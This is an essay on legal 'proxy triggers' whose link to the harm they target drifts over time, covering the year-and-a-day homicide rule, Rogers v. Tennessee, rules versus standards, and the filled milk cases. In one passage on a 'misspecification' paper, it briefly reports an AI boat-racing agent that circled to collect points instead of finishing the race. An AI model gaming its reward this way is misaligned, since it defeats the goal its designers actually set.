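# Legal triggers based on proxies after the underlying risk has changed

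## What a proxy trigger is and how its link to harm weakens

Many laws start to apply when something easy to observe crosses a line: a person's age, a ship's tonnage, the concentration of a chemical, or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Lawmakers usually choose the line because crossing it tends to go along with a harm that officials would struggle to measure case by case. A *proxy trigger* is an observable fact that makes a legal duty or ban apply because it stands in for a harm that is harder to observe. The harm that the rule exists to prevent is its *target harm*. The link between the two can weaken over the years while the wording of the law stays the same. This weakening, called *drift*, leaves legislatures, agencies and courts to work out who should change the line, and how.

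### The year-and-a-day rule

An old example comes from the law of homicide. At common law (law made through judges' decisions rather than statutes), a killing was not murder unless the victim died within a year and a day of the injury. If the victim lived longer, courts presumed that something else had caused the death, and no evidence could overturn the presumption. Courts needed to know whether the injury had caused the death, but that was far harder to establish than how long the victim had lived.

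In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *State of Tennessee v. Wilbert K. Rogers* (1999), Justice Drowota listed the reasons lawyers usually give for the rule. Thirteenth-century doctors could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an old wound had killed someone. Early English jurors also decided cases from their own local knowledge and could not rely on expert testimony. Some judges have also seen the rule as a mercy, because courts once imposed the death penalty for all homicides.

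Lawyers probably attached the medical explanation to a deadline that already existed, and nobody ever tested how well the deadline tracked causation. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997), drawing on the scholar D.E.C. Yale, traces the interval to the Statute of Gloucester of 1278, where it was a deadline for relatives who wanted to bring a private prosecution. In 1321 the Crown could apparently still prosecute after the relatives had run out of time. By 1557 a textbook included the interval in its definition of homicide. The Michigan Supreme Court, one of the courts that later abolished the rule, called it "wooden and arbitrary from the beginning", because it barred a murder conviction even in the rare early case where the prosecution could have proved the cause of death.

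English judges kept applying the year-and-a-day rule, and even extended it, after they had begun to doubt it. In *R v Dyson* (1908), a father had beaten his infant child in November 1906 and again in December 1907, and the child died in March 1908. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of manslaughter for the 1906 beating alone. The appeal court held that this was a mistake, whatever the merits of the rule, because the child had died more than a year and a day after that beating. Eighty years later, a 17-year-old shot himself and survived for more than a year and a day. Another English court extended the rule to coroners' verdicts of suicide in his case, although one of the judges who did so thought it "something of an anachronism".

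By then hospitals could keep badly injured people alive for a long time, which made the rule's results hard to defend. Pamela Banyard died in August 1988, 18 months after a robber's attack left her in a coma. Prosecutors could not charge her attacker with murder, and he received ten years for attempted murder and robbery. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong pointed out that he would have received a life sentence if she had died after 11 months. Michael Gibson died after 16 months in a coma, and the man who had attacked him in the street received two years for causing grievous bodily harm. If the crime was a fatal act of gross negligence, there might be no lesser offence to charge.

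In 1980 the Criminal Law Revision Committee, an advisory body on English criminal law, accepted that medical progress had arguably made the year-and-a-day rule unnecessary. It recommended keeping the rule anyway, on the grounds that nobody should remain at risk of a murder charge almost indefinitely. That is an argument for a time limit on prosecutions, and a presumption about the cause of death is a strange way to provide one. In February 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed abolishing the rule. *Move to end year-and-a-day rule for murder* (Ward, 1995) reported the Commission's complaint that courts were sentencing murderers for lesser crimes. The Home Secretary's written answer in Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary proceedings, shows that the government had agreed by July.

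The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* abolished the rule for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. To address the worry about an endless risk of prosecution, Parliament required the Attorney General's consent for a homicide prosecution if more than three years separate the injury from the death, or if the defendant already has a conviction connected with the same events. Passing the three-year limit therefore triggers a senior lawyer's review, whereas passing the old limit ruled out a homicide prosecution. Parliament also left the old rule in force for acts committed before the new law. Hong Kong's commission recommended abolition without the consent requirement because it considered prosecutors' discretion, the courts' power to halt oppressive proceedings and the burden of proof to be enough protection.

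### *Rogers v. Tennessee* and the limit of fair warning

In the United States, judges themselves abolished the year-and-a-day rule in many states. On 6 May 1994, Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart with a butcher knife. Bowdery's heart stopped during surgery, and although doctors revived him, the loss of oxygen to his brain left him in a coma. He died of a kidney infection on 7 August 1995, about 15 months after the stabbing. The county medical examiner traced the death to the wound, and nobody disputed it. A jury convicted Rogers of second-degree murder. On appeal, he argued that the year-and-a-day rule allowed a conviction for attempted murder at most.

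The Tennessee Supreme Court agreed with Rogers that the rule was still part of the state's common law, then abolished it and upheld the conviction. The court counted ten jurisdictions whose courts had abolished the rule and four whose legislatures had. Four more had repealed statutes that contained it, and in another four the highest court had treated the rule as abolished because a new criminal code omitted it. Of the courts that had directly addressed the issue, only Maryland's had left the decision to the legislature, which abolished the rule soon afterwards.

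These courts saw that pathologists could now trace a death to an old wound, which made the proxy unnecessary. They also saw that hospitals could keep wounded people alive past the deadline, which made the proxy wrong more often. None of the courts that abolished the rule replaced it with a longer interval. The prosecution still had to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, and a time limit added nothing once it could do that directly.

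Rogers's remaining complaint was that a court should not be able to change the criminal law retroactively in his case when a legislature could not. The US Constitution's Ex Post Facto Clause forbids state legislatures to pass laws that make an act criminal, or a crime more serious, after the event. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court found a related limit on judges in the guarantee of due process, after South Carolina's highest court had stretched a trespass statute to cover customers who stayed in a store when staff told them to leave.

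Rogers lost by five votes to four in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001; opinions on FindLaw). Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned that common-law courts have to re-evaluate their doctrines as new circumstances come before them, and that a strict ban on retroactive change would stop them. Due process requires fair warning, so a court may not apply a change in a common-law doctrine of criminal law to past conduct if the change was "unexpected and indefensible" given the law at the time. The majority held that Tennessee's change passed this test because medical science had made the year-and-a-day rule obsolete and most states that had recently considered the rule had dropped it. O'Connor gave the most weight to the rule's minor role in Tennessee law, where reported cases had mentioned it only three times and no murder prosecution had ever been decided on it.

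Justice Scalia, for the dissenters, replied that *Bouie* required warning of what the law is, and a person who looked up Tennessee law in 1994 would have found that this was not murder. He added that most of the other states had changed the rule for future cases only, so even a defendant who foresaw abolition had no reason to foresee retroactive abolition. The dissent's principle does not depend on whether anyone relied on the rule, and the majority's answer on that point is weak. The result is still easy to accept, because it is hard to picture an attacker who relied on the rule.

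Scalia also disputed a common use of the seventeenth-century jurist Edward Coke's maxim that when the reason of a law ceases, the law itself ceases. People often quote it in favour of dropping outdated rules, but Scalia argued that, in context, Coke meant that a rule may no longer apply to particular facts once those facts change. Coke thought that only Parliament could take away a custom that had outlived its reason, and William Blackstone, whose account of English law the American founders read, took a similar view. Modern judges do go further than that with rules that judges made, as Scalia conceded. But the majority's reasoning depends on courts having made the rule in the first place, so it does not similarly allow a court to revise a line that a legislature wrote into a statute.

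### Errors, rules and standards

A trigger is *over-inclusive* when it covers cases that do not pose the target harm, and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases that do. The year-and-a-day rule erred almost entirely by missing real killings, because even when a death fell within the period, the prosecution still had to show that the defendant had caused it.

Many triggers in criminal law err by covering harmless conduct. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) examines offences that punish conduct with little or nothing wrong in it because it goes along with some other wrong that is hard to prove or deter. The classic case is possession of burglary tools. Some statutes list the tools, while others cover anything commonly used for burglary, which in New York has included a screwdriver. In 1956 a federal appeals court struck down one such law because the tools it covered had so many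 honest uses that owning them had no rational connection with criminal intent. Long before, Jeremy Bentham called these crimes "presumed offences" and cited an English law that made it a felony for a mother to conceal the birth of an illegitimate child, since concealment suggested that she had killed the child or meant to. Fissell's *Abstract risk and the politics of the criminal law* observes that the proxy in a law against underage possession of alcohol is two steps from the harm, since a young person may be mature and a person who has a drink may not drink it.

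Most proxy triggers are *rules*, which fix the answer in advance ("65 mph"), rather than *standards*, which leave it to judgment in each case ("drive reasonably"). The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or official gives a standard its content afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) compares a list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply with a ban on releasing "hazardous substances", which leaves a court to decide later which substances those are. The difference is one of degree, since the ban works almost like the list if everyone knows that the court will follow a recent government study of toxicity. Rules can also be subtler than standards. A tax code is a set of rules, and it is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked for a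 fair tax bill.

Rules are exposed to drift because lawmakers fix their content when they write them. A standard gets its content when someone applies it, so it can absorb new knowledge without an amendment. For example, a jury that asks whether a wound caused a death uses current medicine. However, someone has to run that inquiry in every case, and people cannot be sure of the answer before they act.

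Lawmakers keep choosing proxies because they are easy to check, known in advance and hard to dispute. A clerk can read a bank's total assets off its balance sheet, and an online platform can count its users and plan for the duties that more users will bring. Being hard to dispute matters when the regulated party can afford good lawyers. For example, US law subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer supervision, a threshold cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Regulators and bankers could argue for years about whether a particular bank's failure would endanger the financial system, and the asset threshold avoids most of that argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, defends imperfect proxies as often easier to administer and communicate, and more predictable for the companies.

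A rough proxy is easier to justify when the consequence of crossing the line is mild. Many triggers are only a first filter. In ecological risk assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, one of the cases in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a contaminant concentration above a set level leads to a fuller study of the site. In the European Union, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the systemic risks of its service. In these cases, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary study, whereas the year-and-a-day rule stopped the inquiry altogether.

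### Four causes of drift

Drift has four main causes, and each leaves its own kind of error.

- The world changes. Life-support machines keep the victims of stabbings alive past the anniversary of the attack.
- Measurement improves. A ban on any detectable trace of a pesticide catches smaller and more harmless amounts as laboratory instruments get better.
- People design around the line. A burglar leaves the crowbar that the statute lists at home and carries a tool that it omits.
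- General growth carries ordinary cases over the line. In 1972 US regulators made banks report cash transactions above $10,000 as a check on hidden criminal money, and inflation then pushed more and more everyday payments past that figure.

Unlike the other causes, better measurement can discredit a trigger without changing what it catches. The year-and-a-day rule had always excluded some homicides. Modern pathology made those errors visible and gave courts, for the first time, a direct test of causation as an alternative to the rule.

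An invented example shows how much a trigger's link to harm can weaken. Of 1,000 items, 50 are dangerous. The trigger at first flags 60 items, 45 of them dangerous. Some years later, 50 of the 1,000 items are still dangerous, but the trigger flags 200, 20 of them dangerous.

| | At first | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 60 | 200 |
| Dangerous items flagged | 45 | 20 |
| Harmless items flagged | 15 | 180 |
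| Dangerous items missed | 5 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45/60 = 75% | 20/200 = 10% |
| Share of dangers caught | 45/50 = 90% | 20/50 = 40% |

The trigger now makes more errors of both kinds. Over-inclusive errors, the harmless items it flags, have risen from 15 to 180, and under-inclusive errors, the dangerous items it misses, have risen from 5 to 30. How much each kind matters depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a miss. The trigger still does better than chance, since 20 of the 200 items it flags are dangerous, while a random selection of 200 would be expected to include 10. Its defenders can therefore truthfully say that flagged items are riskier than average.

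The two percentages need not fall together. If only growth occurred, the trigger would still flag the same 45 dangerous items, along with many more harmless ones. Evasion alone would leave the 15 harmless flags in place while the trigger missed dangerous items it used to flag. Raising the threshold can reduce the harmless flags but cannot undo the evasion. A higher threshold flags only a subset of what the lower one flagged, so it can exclude many of the 180 harmless items but cannot catch any of the 30 dangerous items that already fall below the lower one.

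### Tools for repair

Legal scholars have long looked for ways to keep the benefits of rules without being stuck with their mistakes. In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) argued for accepting "legitimate rule revision", in which officials and citizens may soften a rule's hard edges. Legislatures have six common tools for this.

In an amendment, the legislature rewrites or repeals the trigger, as the UK Parliament did in 1996. Indexing ties the threshold to a published figure, such as a consumer price index, so that it changes without a new vote. In a delegated update, an agency or executive body changes the threshold under a power the legislature gave it. Periodic review requires officials to re-examine the trigger at set intervals and report on whether it still works. A sunset clause ends the provision on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A rebuttable presumption keeps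 the trigger but lets the regulated party prove that its own case does not pose the harm the law targets.

The tools for updating a trigger differ in what happens when nobody acts. An indexed threshold keeps adjusting, and a provision with a sunset clause lapses even if it is still useful. A trigger that can be changed only by amendment stays the same, however poorly it now tracks the risk. Review and delegated updates require an official to act, but not a legislature.

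The tools also suit different causes of drift. Indexing corrects a threshold that inflation has made outdated, but it does not address evasion. A rebuttable presumption helps only with over-inclusion, because people the trigger misses will not come forward to prove that they are dangerous. Bystranowski and Mungan recommend a similar tool, an affirmative defence for people charged with proxy crimes, to keep the benefits of such offences while reducing the harm to innocent people.

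Lawmakers can also use a rebuttable presumption to weaken the protection that the old rule gave one party. California extended its version of the year-and-a-day rule to three years and a day. Its legislature later amended section 194 of the Penal Code so that a death after that period raises only a presumption that the killing was not criminal, which the prosecution may rebut.

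## The arguments for keeping and for dropping an outdated trigger

California prosecutors may rebut the old presumption because the legislature gave them that power. More often, nobody has been given such a power, and a judge or official must decide what to do about a trigger that is still the law but plainly no longer tracks the harm it targets. That decision should depend partly on who ought to have the power to correct a rule, and partly on how much harm the mistakes do.

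### Following a rule whose reason has failed

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, made the best-known case for applying such a rule anyway in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and, more briefly, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). Every rule generalises, so it gets some cases wrong from the start. A minimum driving age of sixteen stands in for responsible driving, and lawmakers know that the two do not match exactly. An official can treat that generalisation as a rule of thumb and drop it when it gives the wrong answer, or treat it as *entrenched*, which means that its wording gives a reason to act even when doing so conflicts with its purpose. Schauer thinks only entrenched generalisations are rules, because a rule that an institution may set aside whenever the reasons behind it favour a different result "is not a rule at all" for that institution.

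That is a point about definitions, and it does not show that anyone should want rules. Schauer's practical argument starts from the fact that officials make mistakes too. A judge with the power to correct a rule's bad results will fix some and add others. Suppose that judges who always follow the rule reach six wrong results in a thousand, and judges who may depart from it reach ten. Schauer sees nothing immoral in preferring the first system, and a single unjust result does not prove that judges should have the power to depart. Drift undermines this argument. The rule produces more wrong results over the years, while the judges' own errors need not increase, so at some point judges who may depart from the rule will make fewer errors than judges who always follow it.

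Schauer's argument about power is stronger. Rules divide decisions among institutions, and the division fails if each official may change it. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators, as a rough guarantee of maturity. If Congress decided that thirty-five had become a better measure, it might be right, but most people would still say the decision was not its to make. The Constitution also guarantees a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars. Inflation since 1791 has made that sum trivial, yet courts do not substitute a modern equivalent. Schauer applies the same reasoning to a police officer who is sure that an unauthorised wiretap would do more good than harm.

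He accepts that letting judges revise rules can be a safety valve, and that whether they should have this power depends on the institution, the country and the period. American law, as he describes it, gives rules presumptive force: a judge follows the rule unless there is a very strong reason against it. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a badly drafted statute told holders of mining claims to file before December 31. The claimants filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they were too late. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), by contrast, New York's highest court refused to let a murderer inherit under his victim's will, although the ordinary rules of inheritance would have let him. On this account, judges would seldom have a strong enough reason to set aside a trigger that slowly becomes outdated, because its results are usually mildly wrong rather than outrageous.

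Schauer also notes that judges can narrow a rule more easily than they can extend it. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can easily admit a guide dog, but if it uses the same rule to exclude bears and pigs, it seems to claim more power. Courts are therefore better placed to excuse harmless cases a trigger covers than to add dangerous ones it misses.

Many lawyers would put predictability first among the reasons to keep a trigger, though Schauer considers that argument overstated. A trigger remains just as predictable after the underlying risk has changed. A bank still knows which duties apply to it, however poorly an asset threshold now tracks risk. That certainty is as valuable to someone who wants to stay just under the threshold as it is to a bank that has planned around it.

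Others argue that the legislature should amend outdated triggers, because it can hear from everyone affected and choose among repairs such as indexing or a new measure, while a court can usually only decide the case in front of it. Some state courts have applied this view even to judge-made rules. When most courts abolished common-law immunities from injury suits, a few insisted that only the legislature could do so.

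### When the reason ceases

The opposing tradition rests on the maxim that Scalia discussed in *Rogers*, that a law ceases when its reason does (*cessante ratione legis, cessat ipsa lex*). American courts have used it in the broad sense, whatever Coke meant by it. In *Funk v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court relied on it to let a wife testify in her husband's defence. The common law had barred spouses on the ground that their interest in the result made them likely to lie. By 1933 courts let other interested witnesses testify, including defendants themselves, and left juries to judge their honesty, so the reason for the ban no longer applied.

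The maxim is persuasive for a judge-made rule, which judges can drop when the reason for it no longer holds. It is much weaker against a statute, whose authority comes from a legislature's vote. Guido Calabresi, then a Yale law professor, argued that judges should have a similar power over statutes in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (Calabresi 1982).

Judges once made most American law and could revise it as they went along. Calabresi began with the twentieth-century change in which legislatures replaced much of that law with statutes, which judges could not revise. A statute needs a majority only once, to pass, and after that its supporters only have to prevent a vote on changing it. It can therefore stay in force for decades after losing the support it would need to pass again. In one of his examples, Connecticut statutes made it hard for towns to leave a regional school district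 once they had joined. The state's highest court later required equal representation by population on school boards, which upset the arrangement those statutes had protected, but the statutes stayed in place.

He thought that judges were already getting rid of such laws without admitting it. Some struck them down on weak constitutional grounds. Others found procedural reasons not to enforce them, or interpreted them to mean something that nobody had enacted. These evasions do damage. A constitutional ruling, for instance, stops the legislature from passing the law again even if a majority wants it.

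Calabresi proposed that courts openly treat old statutes somewhat as they treat their own precedents. A judge would first ask whether the statute still fits the surrounding body of law, including newer statutes and decisions. If it does not, and there is little sign that a current majority supports it, the court could revise it or set it aside, or warn the legislature that it will do so unless the legislature acts. Legislators could always re-enact the law, but the burden of winning a vote would move from its opponents to its supporters.

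The obvious objection is that judges have no democratic mandate to remove outdated statutes. Calabresi answered that the legislature keeps the last word, and that courts already exercise this power in worse ways. But legislative inertia also works against re-enactment. A law that would pass easily if it reached a vote may never reach one, so the court's provisional ruling can become permanent. Many statutes are also bargains, in which one side gave something up in return for a law that would be hard to repeal. If a court removes the law, that side does not get its concession back. Calabresi could reply that inertia has to disadvantage someone, and that a statute at odds with the rest of the law has a weak claim to its protection. That seems right for some statutes, but it does not solve the problem of the broken bargain.

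Judges would also have to guess what a legislature would do. A 1952 statute still generally bars recent members of a communist party from US citizenship. Today's Congress might plausibly vote for it, although it looks like a relic of the early Cold War. Calabresi tried to limit the guesswork by making fit with the surrounding law the main test, since judges compare legal rules all the time. This test is awkward for drifted triggers. A cash-reporting threshold eroded by inflation, for example, may fit the surrounding law perfectly well even though it no longer fits the facts.

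Finally, judges who can openly rewrite statutes may do so too often. A judge who has to pretend to be interpreting a statute will probably rewrite fewer. Calabresi's book examines the uses of subterfuge as well as its abuses, but he chose candour because people can criticise and limit a power only if they can see it. Cox (1983), in *Guido Calabresi, A Common Law For The Age of Statutes*, praised the depth and even the beauty of the argument but judged the diagnosis and the prescription differently.

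American courts have never adopted the proposal as a general doctrine. In the late 1970s a Minnesota legislator drafted a similar bill, which would have let courts revise laws past a certain age much as they revise the common law. The bill avoids the most serious part of the democratic objection, because the legislature itself would give courts this power.

### Laws that lapse with their technology

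A trigger might also be written to expire on its own. The law professor Paul Ohm defended such laws in *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*, a 2010 symposium issue of Texas Law Review. He argued that naming a particular technology in a law is useful because the law stops mattering when people abandon that technology, and legislators then have to debate the replacement on its own merits. A technology-neutral law, by contrast, extends automatically to inventions that nobody considered when it passed.

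Ohm first set out the opposing case, which is that laws should treat similar technologies alike, keep up with change and spare legislators from having to predict it. His main example was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which imposed strict procedures on US agencies if they intercepted a foreigner's calls from a cable inside the United States, and almost none if they took them from a satellite link. Officials told Congress that the means of transmission had served as a proxy for the kind of person under surveillance. In 1978 most international calls travelled through the air and most local calls by wire. Telephone companies later moved international traffic to undersea cables, and the procedures began to cover foreign targets whom, according to the officials, Congress had meant to leave out. Congress removed the distinction for those targets, temporarily in 2007 and then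 in a longer-lasting law in 2008. Ohm worried that the same low standard would now apply to any future technology, even one that invaded privacy in new ways.

The example also shows a weakness in the expiry argument. Cables became dominant, so a trigger tied to them came to cover more cases instead of lapsing.

The Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986, has a similar problem. It lets the government obtain the contents of some emails without a warrant once they have been in storage for more than 180 days. When storage was expensive, that was a plausible sign of an abandoned message, but people now keep their email for years. Georgetown Law's conference announcement *Installing Updates to ECPA* (2026) notes that the 1986 law looks much the same after four decades. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications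 Act*, call that act's rules "frozen in time" and want to replace them with a single warrant requirement. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, concludes that communications law needs technology-neutral rules, a conclusion Ohm resisted.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 did, in effect, expire. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a household standard and required royalties on the sale of digital recording equipment, but the Act's definitions left out music stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the player fell outside the Act, while recognising that this would "effectively eviscerate" the law. *The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, counts the outcome as a failure because Congress had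 wanted to limit repeated digital copying. On Ohm's reasoning, it was better for the law to lapse than for judges to stretch it over a device that Congress had not debated, but a lapse does not make Congress write a new law.

The paper is about laws that rely unsuccessfully on proxy terms or measures. It borrows the word "misspecification" from AI research, where a system trained on a rough measure of its designers' goal may score well while missing the goal. In one experiment, an AI player in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. The legal proxies fail in several ways. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that complied with the treaty by entering an orbital path but coming down before completing a circuit. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was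 faulty from the start because its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

The paper's remedies include frequent review, faster updates and a clause that states the law's purpose and requires courts to read every provision in light of it. Even a judge who normally sticks to the text has to follow such an instruction. A purpose clause therefore gives courts some of the flexibility Calabresi proposed, and because the legislature has consented, it also meets Schauer's concern about who decides. It will help most with words such as "vehicle" or "orbit", since a court could not plausibly use it to read a limit of 180 days as two years.

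### What drift does to the price of a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued on economic grounds that a rule costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often, as with speeding. When events are rare and varied, a standard is cheaper because only the few cases that arise have to be judged.

The comparison fits in one line. Let *W* be the extra cost of writing a rule, *s* the cost of judging one case individually, and *r* the cost per case of applying the rule, including its mistakes. Over *n* cases the rule pays if

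*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *W*.

Drift raises *r*, as the example of 1,000 items, 50 of them dangerous, shows. Suppose a missed danger costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and an individual assessment, which is always correct, costs 6. Before drift, the trigger missed 5 dangers and raised 15 false alarms, for a total of 515, or about 0.5 per item. After drift, it misses 30 and raises 180, for a total of 3,180, or about 3.2 per item. The saving over individual assessment falls from about 5.5 per item to 2.8. If the rule cost 10,000 to write, recovering that cost would take about 1,800 items at the old error rate and about 3,500 at the new one.

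A legislature that keeps an existing trigger has only the harm from the trigger's mistakes to bear, because the drafting is already done. A replacement has to prevent enough of that harm to justify the work of drafting it before it too becomes outdated. This favours keeping a mediocre trigger for some time, especially where the technology changes quickly.

Having no rule costs 5,000, because all 50 dangers get through, and assessing every item costs 6,000. If lawmakers add another trigger that catches 20 of the missed dangers but causes 40 more false alarms, the total falls to 1,220, made up of 10 missed dangers at 100 each and 220 false alarms at 1 each. The table shows the effect of changing one cost at a time.

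| | Original costs | False alarm costs 20 | Missed danger costs 1,000 | Assessment costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the trigger | 3,180 | 6,600 | 30,180 | 3,180 |
| Have no rule | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Assess every item | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Add another trigger | 1,220 | 5,400 | 10,220 | 1,220 |

Keeping the old trigger is better than having no rule as long as a false alarm costs less than about 11, or one-ninth of the cost of a missed danger. A false alarm may cost well below that if the trigger only requires a report, but can easily cost more if it bans a product. At a cost of 20, keeping the trigger is the worst of the four options and having no rule is the best. Even then, officials could lower the total cost by keeping both triggers but assessing the 260 flagged items before imposing any burden. The assessments would cost 1,560 and the 10 missed dangers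 1,000, for a total of 2,560.

Assessing every case produces the lowest total loss if a missed danger counts as a loss of 1,000, or if each assessment counts as a loss of 1. Modern pathology similarly reduced the burden of assessing cases under the year-and-a-day rule.

At the original costs, missed dangers account for 3,000 of the old trigger's total cost of 3,180, and these are the errors that courts are least able to correct. They are also hard to detect. The owners of the 180 harmless items that the trigger flags know about it and can complain, but nobody complains about the 30 dangerous items among the 800 it does not flag. To find those, a regulator has to check unflagged items. A random sample of 100 would cost 600 to assess and would contain about four dangerous items on average.

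## Filled milk and the power of courts to strike down outdated statutes

American courts never accepted the general power that Calabresi wanted for them, but they can refuse to enforce a statute that violates the Constitution. Some statutes are constitutional only because certain facts are true. The *changed-circumstances argument* is that such a statute becomes invalid when those facts are no longer true. Judges developed much of the law on this argument during one company's long campaign to sell canned milk made with vegetable oil.

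### The ban and the rent case

Filled milk is skimmed milk in which vegetable oil, usually coconut oil in the 1920s, replaces the butterfat. It was cheaper to make than whole milk, and in cans it looked and tasted like ordinary evaporated milk. In the Filled Milk Act of 1923, Congress banned shipping it across state lines, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison. The Act used the source of the fat as its proxy trigger, covering any product that resembled milk and contained fat or oil from anything other than milk.

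The ban used the source of the fat as a proxy for two harms, which the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised from congressional committee reports. Butterfat contains vitamins that vegetable oils lack, so children who drank filled milk instead of whole milk could become undernourished. Dealers also told customers that filled milk was just as good, and in many parts of the country customers could not read the labels. *A Post-Script to Carolene Products* (Strong, 1988) says the dairy industry obtained the ban after winning similar laws against margarine. If the real aim was to protect dairy sales, the source of the fat never became outdated as a trigger.

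A year after Congress passed the Act, a rent dispute gave its opponents their main precedent. The First World War had drawn many government workers to Washington, and in 1919 Congress gave a commission control over rents there for two years. It extended the law in 1921 and again in May 1922, when it declared that the housing emergency still existed and kept the law in force until 1924. That August the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and the owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

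In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Holmes held for the U.S. Supreme Court that a law that depends on an emergency or some other state of facts "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change". Courts owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts, but a declaration about the future is only a prediction. Holmes noted that the government now needed fewer workers and that builders had been busy. If the only question had been whether the law was in force in 1924, he would have had to say that it was not. But the commission's order dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for a local judge to determine what the housing market had been like then.

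The rent law was easy to challenge with this argument. Congress had tied it to an emergency and given it an end date, so it was clear which facts the law depended on. Most statutes do not specify the facts they depend on.

### The two statements in *Carolene Products*

In the 1930s prosecutors charged the Carolene Products Company with shipping "Milnut", a mixture of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. The trial judge dismissed the charge before hearing any evidence. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), and Justice Stone's opinion became the starting point for modern *rational-basis review*. Under this lenient test, which courts apply to most economic regulation, a law stands if any conceivable facts could reasonably support it.

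Within two pages, Stone made two statements that are hard to reconcile. Citing *Chastleton*, he said that someone may challenge a law resting on a particular state of facts by showing the court that "those facts have ceased to exist". He then limited the inquiry to whether "any state of facts either known or which could reasonably be assumed" supports the law. If the question is "at least debatable", the legislature decides it, and neither a judge nor a jury may weigh the evidence and decide otherwise.

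On its own, the promise about facts that have ceased to exist suggests a trial in which nutritionists testify for both sides and the judge decides whether filled milk is still dangerous. The limit leaves little point in such a trial, because the government wins if the experts really disagree. It also lets the government defend the law with reasons that Congress never gave, so the challenger has to refute every reason that a sensible legislator might have had. If a law had four possible justifications, and a challenger had an independent 70% chance of disproving each, the challenger would disprove all four only about 24% of the time.

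Only four of the seven participating justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Butler, who agreed with the result, would have let the company prove at trial that the claims about health and fraud had no substantial foundation.

Stone also left room for a maker to show that its product, though within the banned class, was so different from the rest that the reason for the ban did not apply. But he added that a court may consider how hard it would be for officials to exempt the product. This weakens the remedy for over-inclusion, because lawmakers usually choose a proxy for the ease of applying a simple rule.

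For a time, courts may have taken the invitation to produce evidence more seriously than they do now. *When Rational Basis Review Bit* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, proposes returning to the *Carolene* era's approach. An extract on Legal History Blog (2025) dates the end of that era to *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), in which the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that favoured optometrists over opticians. But Carolene Products did not benefit much from the earlier approach, as its second Supreme Court case shows.

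By the 1940s the company was adding fish liver oil, which supplied vitamins A and D, and labelling its cans truthfully. Prosecutors charged it again, along with its president and vice-president. The defendants offered to prove that food technology had improved since 1923 and that filled milk could now match whole milk in those vitamins. The trial judge refused to hear the evidence. In *Carolene Products Co. v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the product was wholesome but still upheld the convictions. Nutrition had been only one of Congress's reasons for the ban. Shoppers still could not tell filled milk from evaporated milk, and Congress had left the Act in force. The Court would strike down such a law only on "a clear and convincing showing" that it had no rational basis.

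Strong reasonably objects that once the two products were equally nutritious, the risk of confusion could not justify destroying one of them. In 1923, a shopper who mistook filled milk for evaporated milk took home less nutritious food, but by 1944 she lost at most the difference in price. The Court answered that Congress had considered labelling and judged it inadequate. Hotels and ice-cream makers, for example, bought filled milk in bulk, and their customers never saw a label. This is a reason for some regulation but only a weak reason for a total ban, though a weak reason is enough under rational-basis review.

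### Milnot wins

Carolene Products renamed itself the Milnot Company in 1950. It sold its product, now a blend of skimmed milk and soya oil with added vitamins, only in the states where it had factories. Meanwhile, other firms began to sell imitation milks and non-dairy creamers. Some of these combined vegetable oil with sodium caseinate, a powder made by treating skimmed milk with acid. Federal officials considered such products outside the definition of filled milk and allowed their sale across state lines.

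The company sued for the right to do the same and won in *Milnot Company v. Richardson* (1972), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois. The government argued that the Supreme Court had already ruled against the company twice on the matter. Judge Morgan, relying on *Chastleton*, replied that an old judgment does not bar a new case when the facts have changed. At least six products sold across the country looked and poured almost exactly like milk or evaporated milk. Customers were at least as likely to mistake those for milk as they were to mistake Milnot for it, and he thought there was no longer any real danger with either. He also noted that filled-milk laws had been repealed in five states and struck down by courts in six, and that little was known about the cholesterol in animal fat when Congress passed the Act. He held the Act unconstitutional as applied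 to Milnot.

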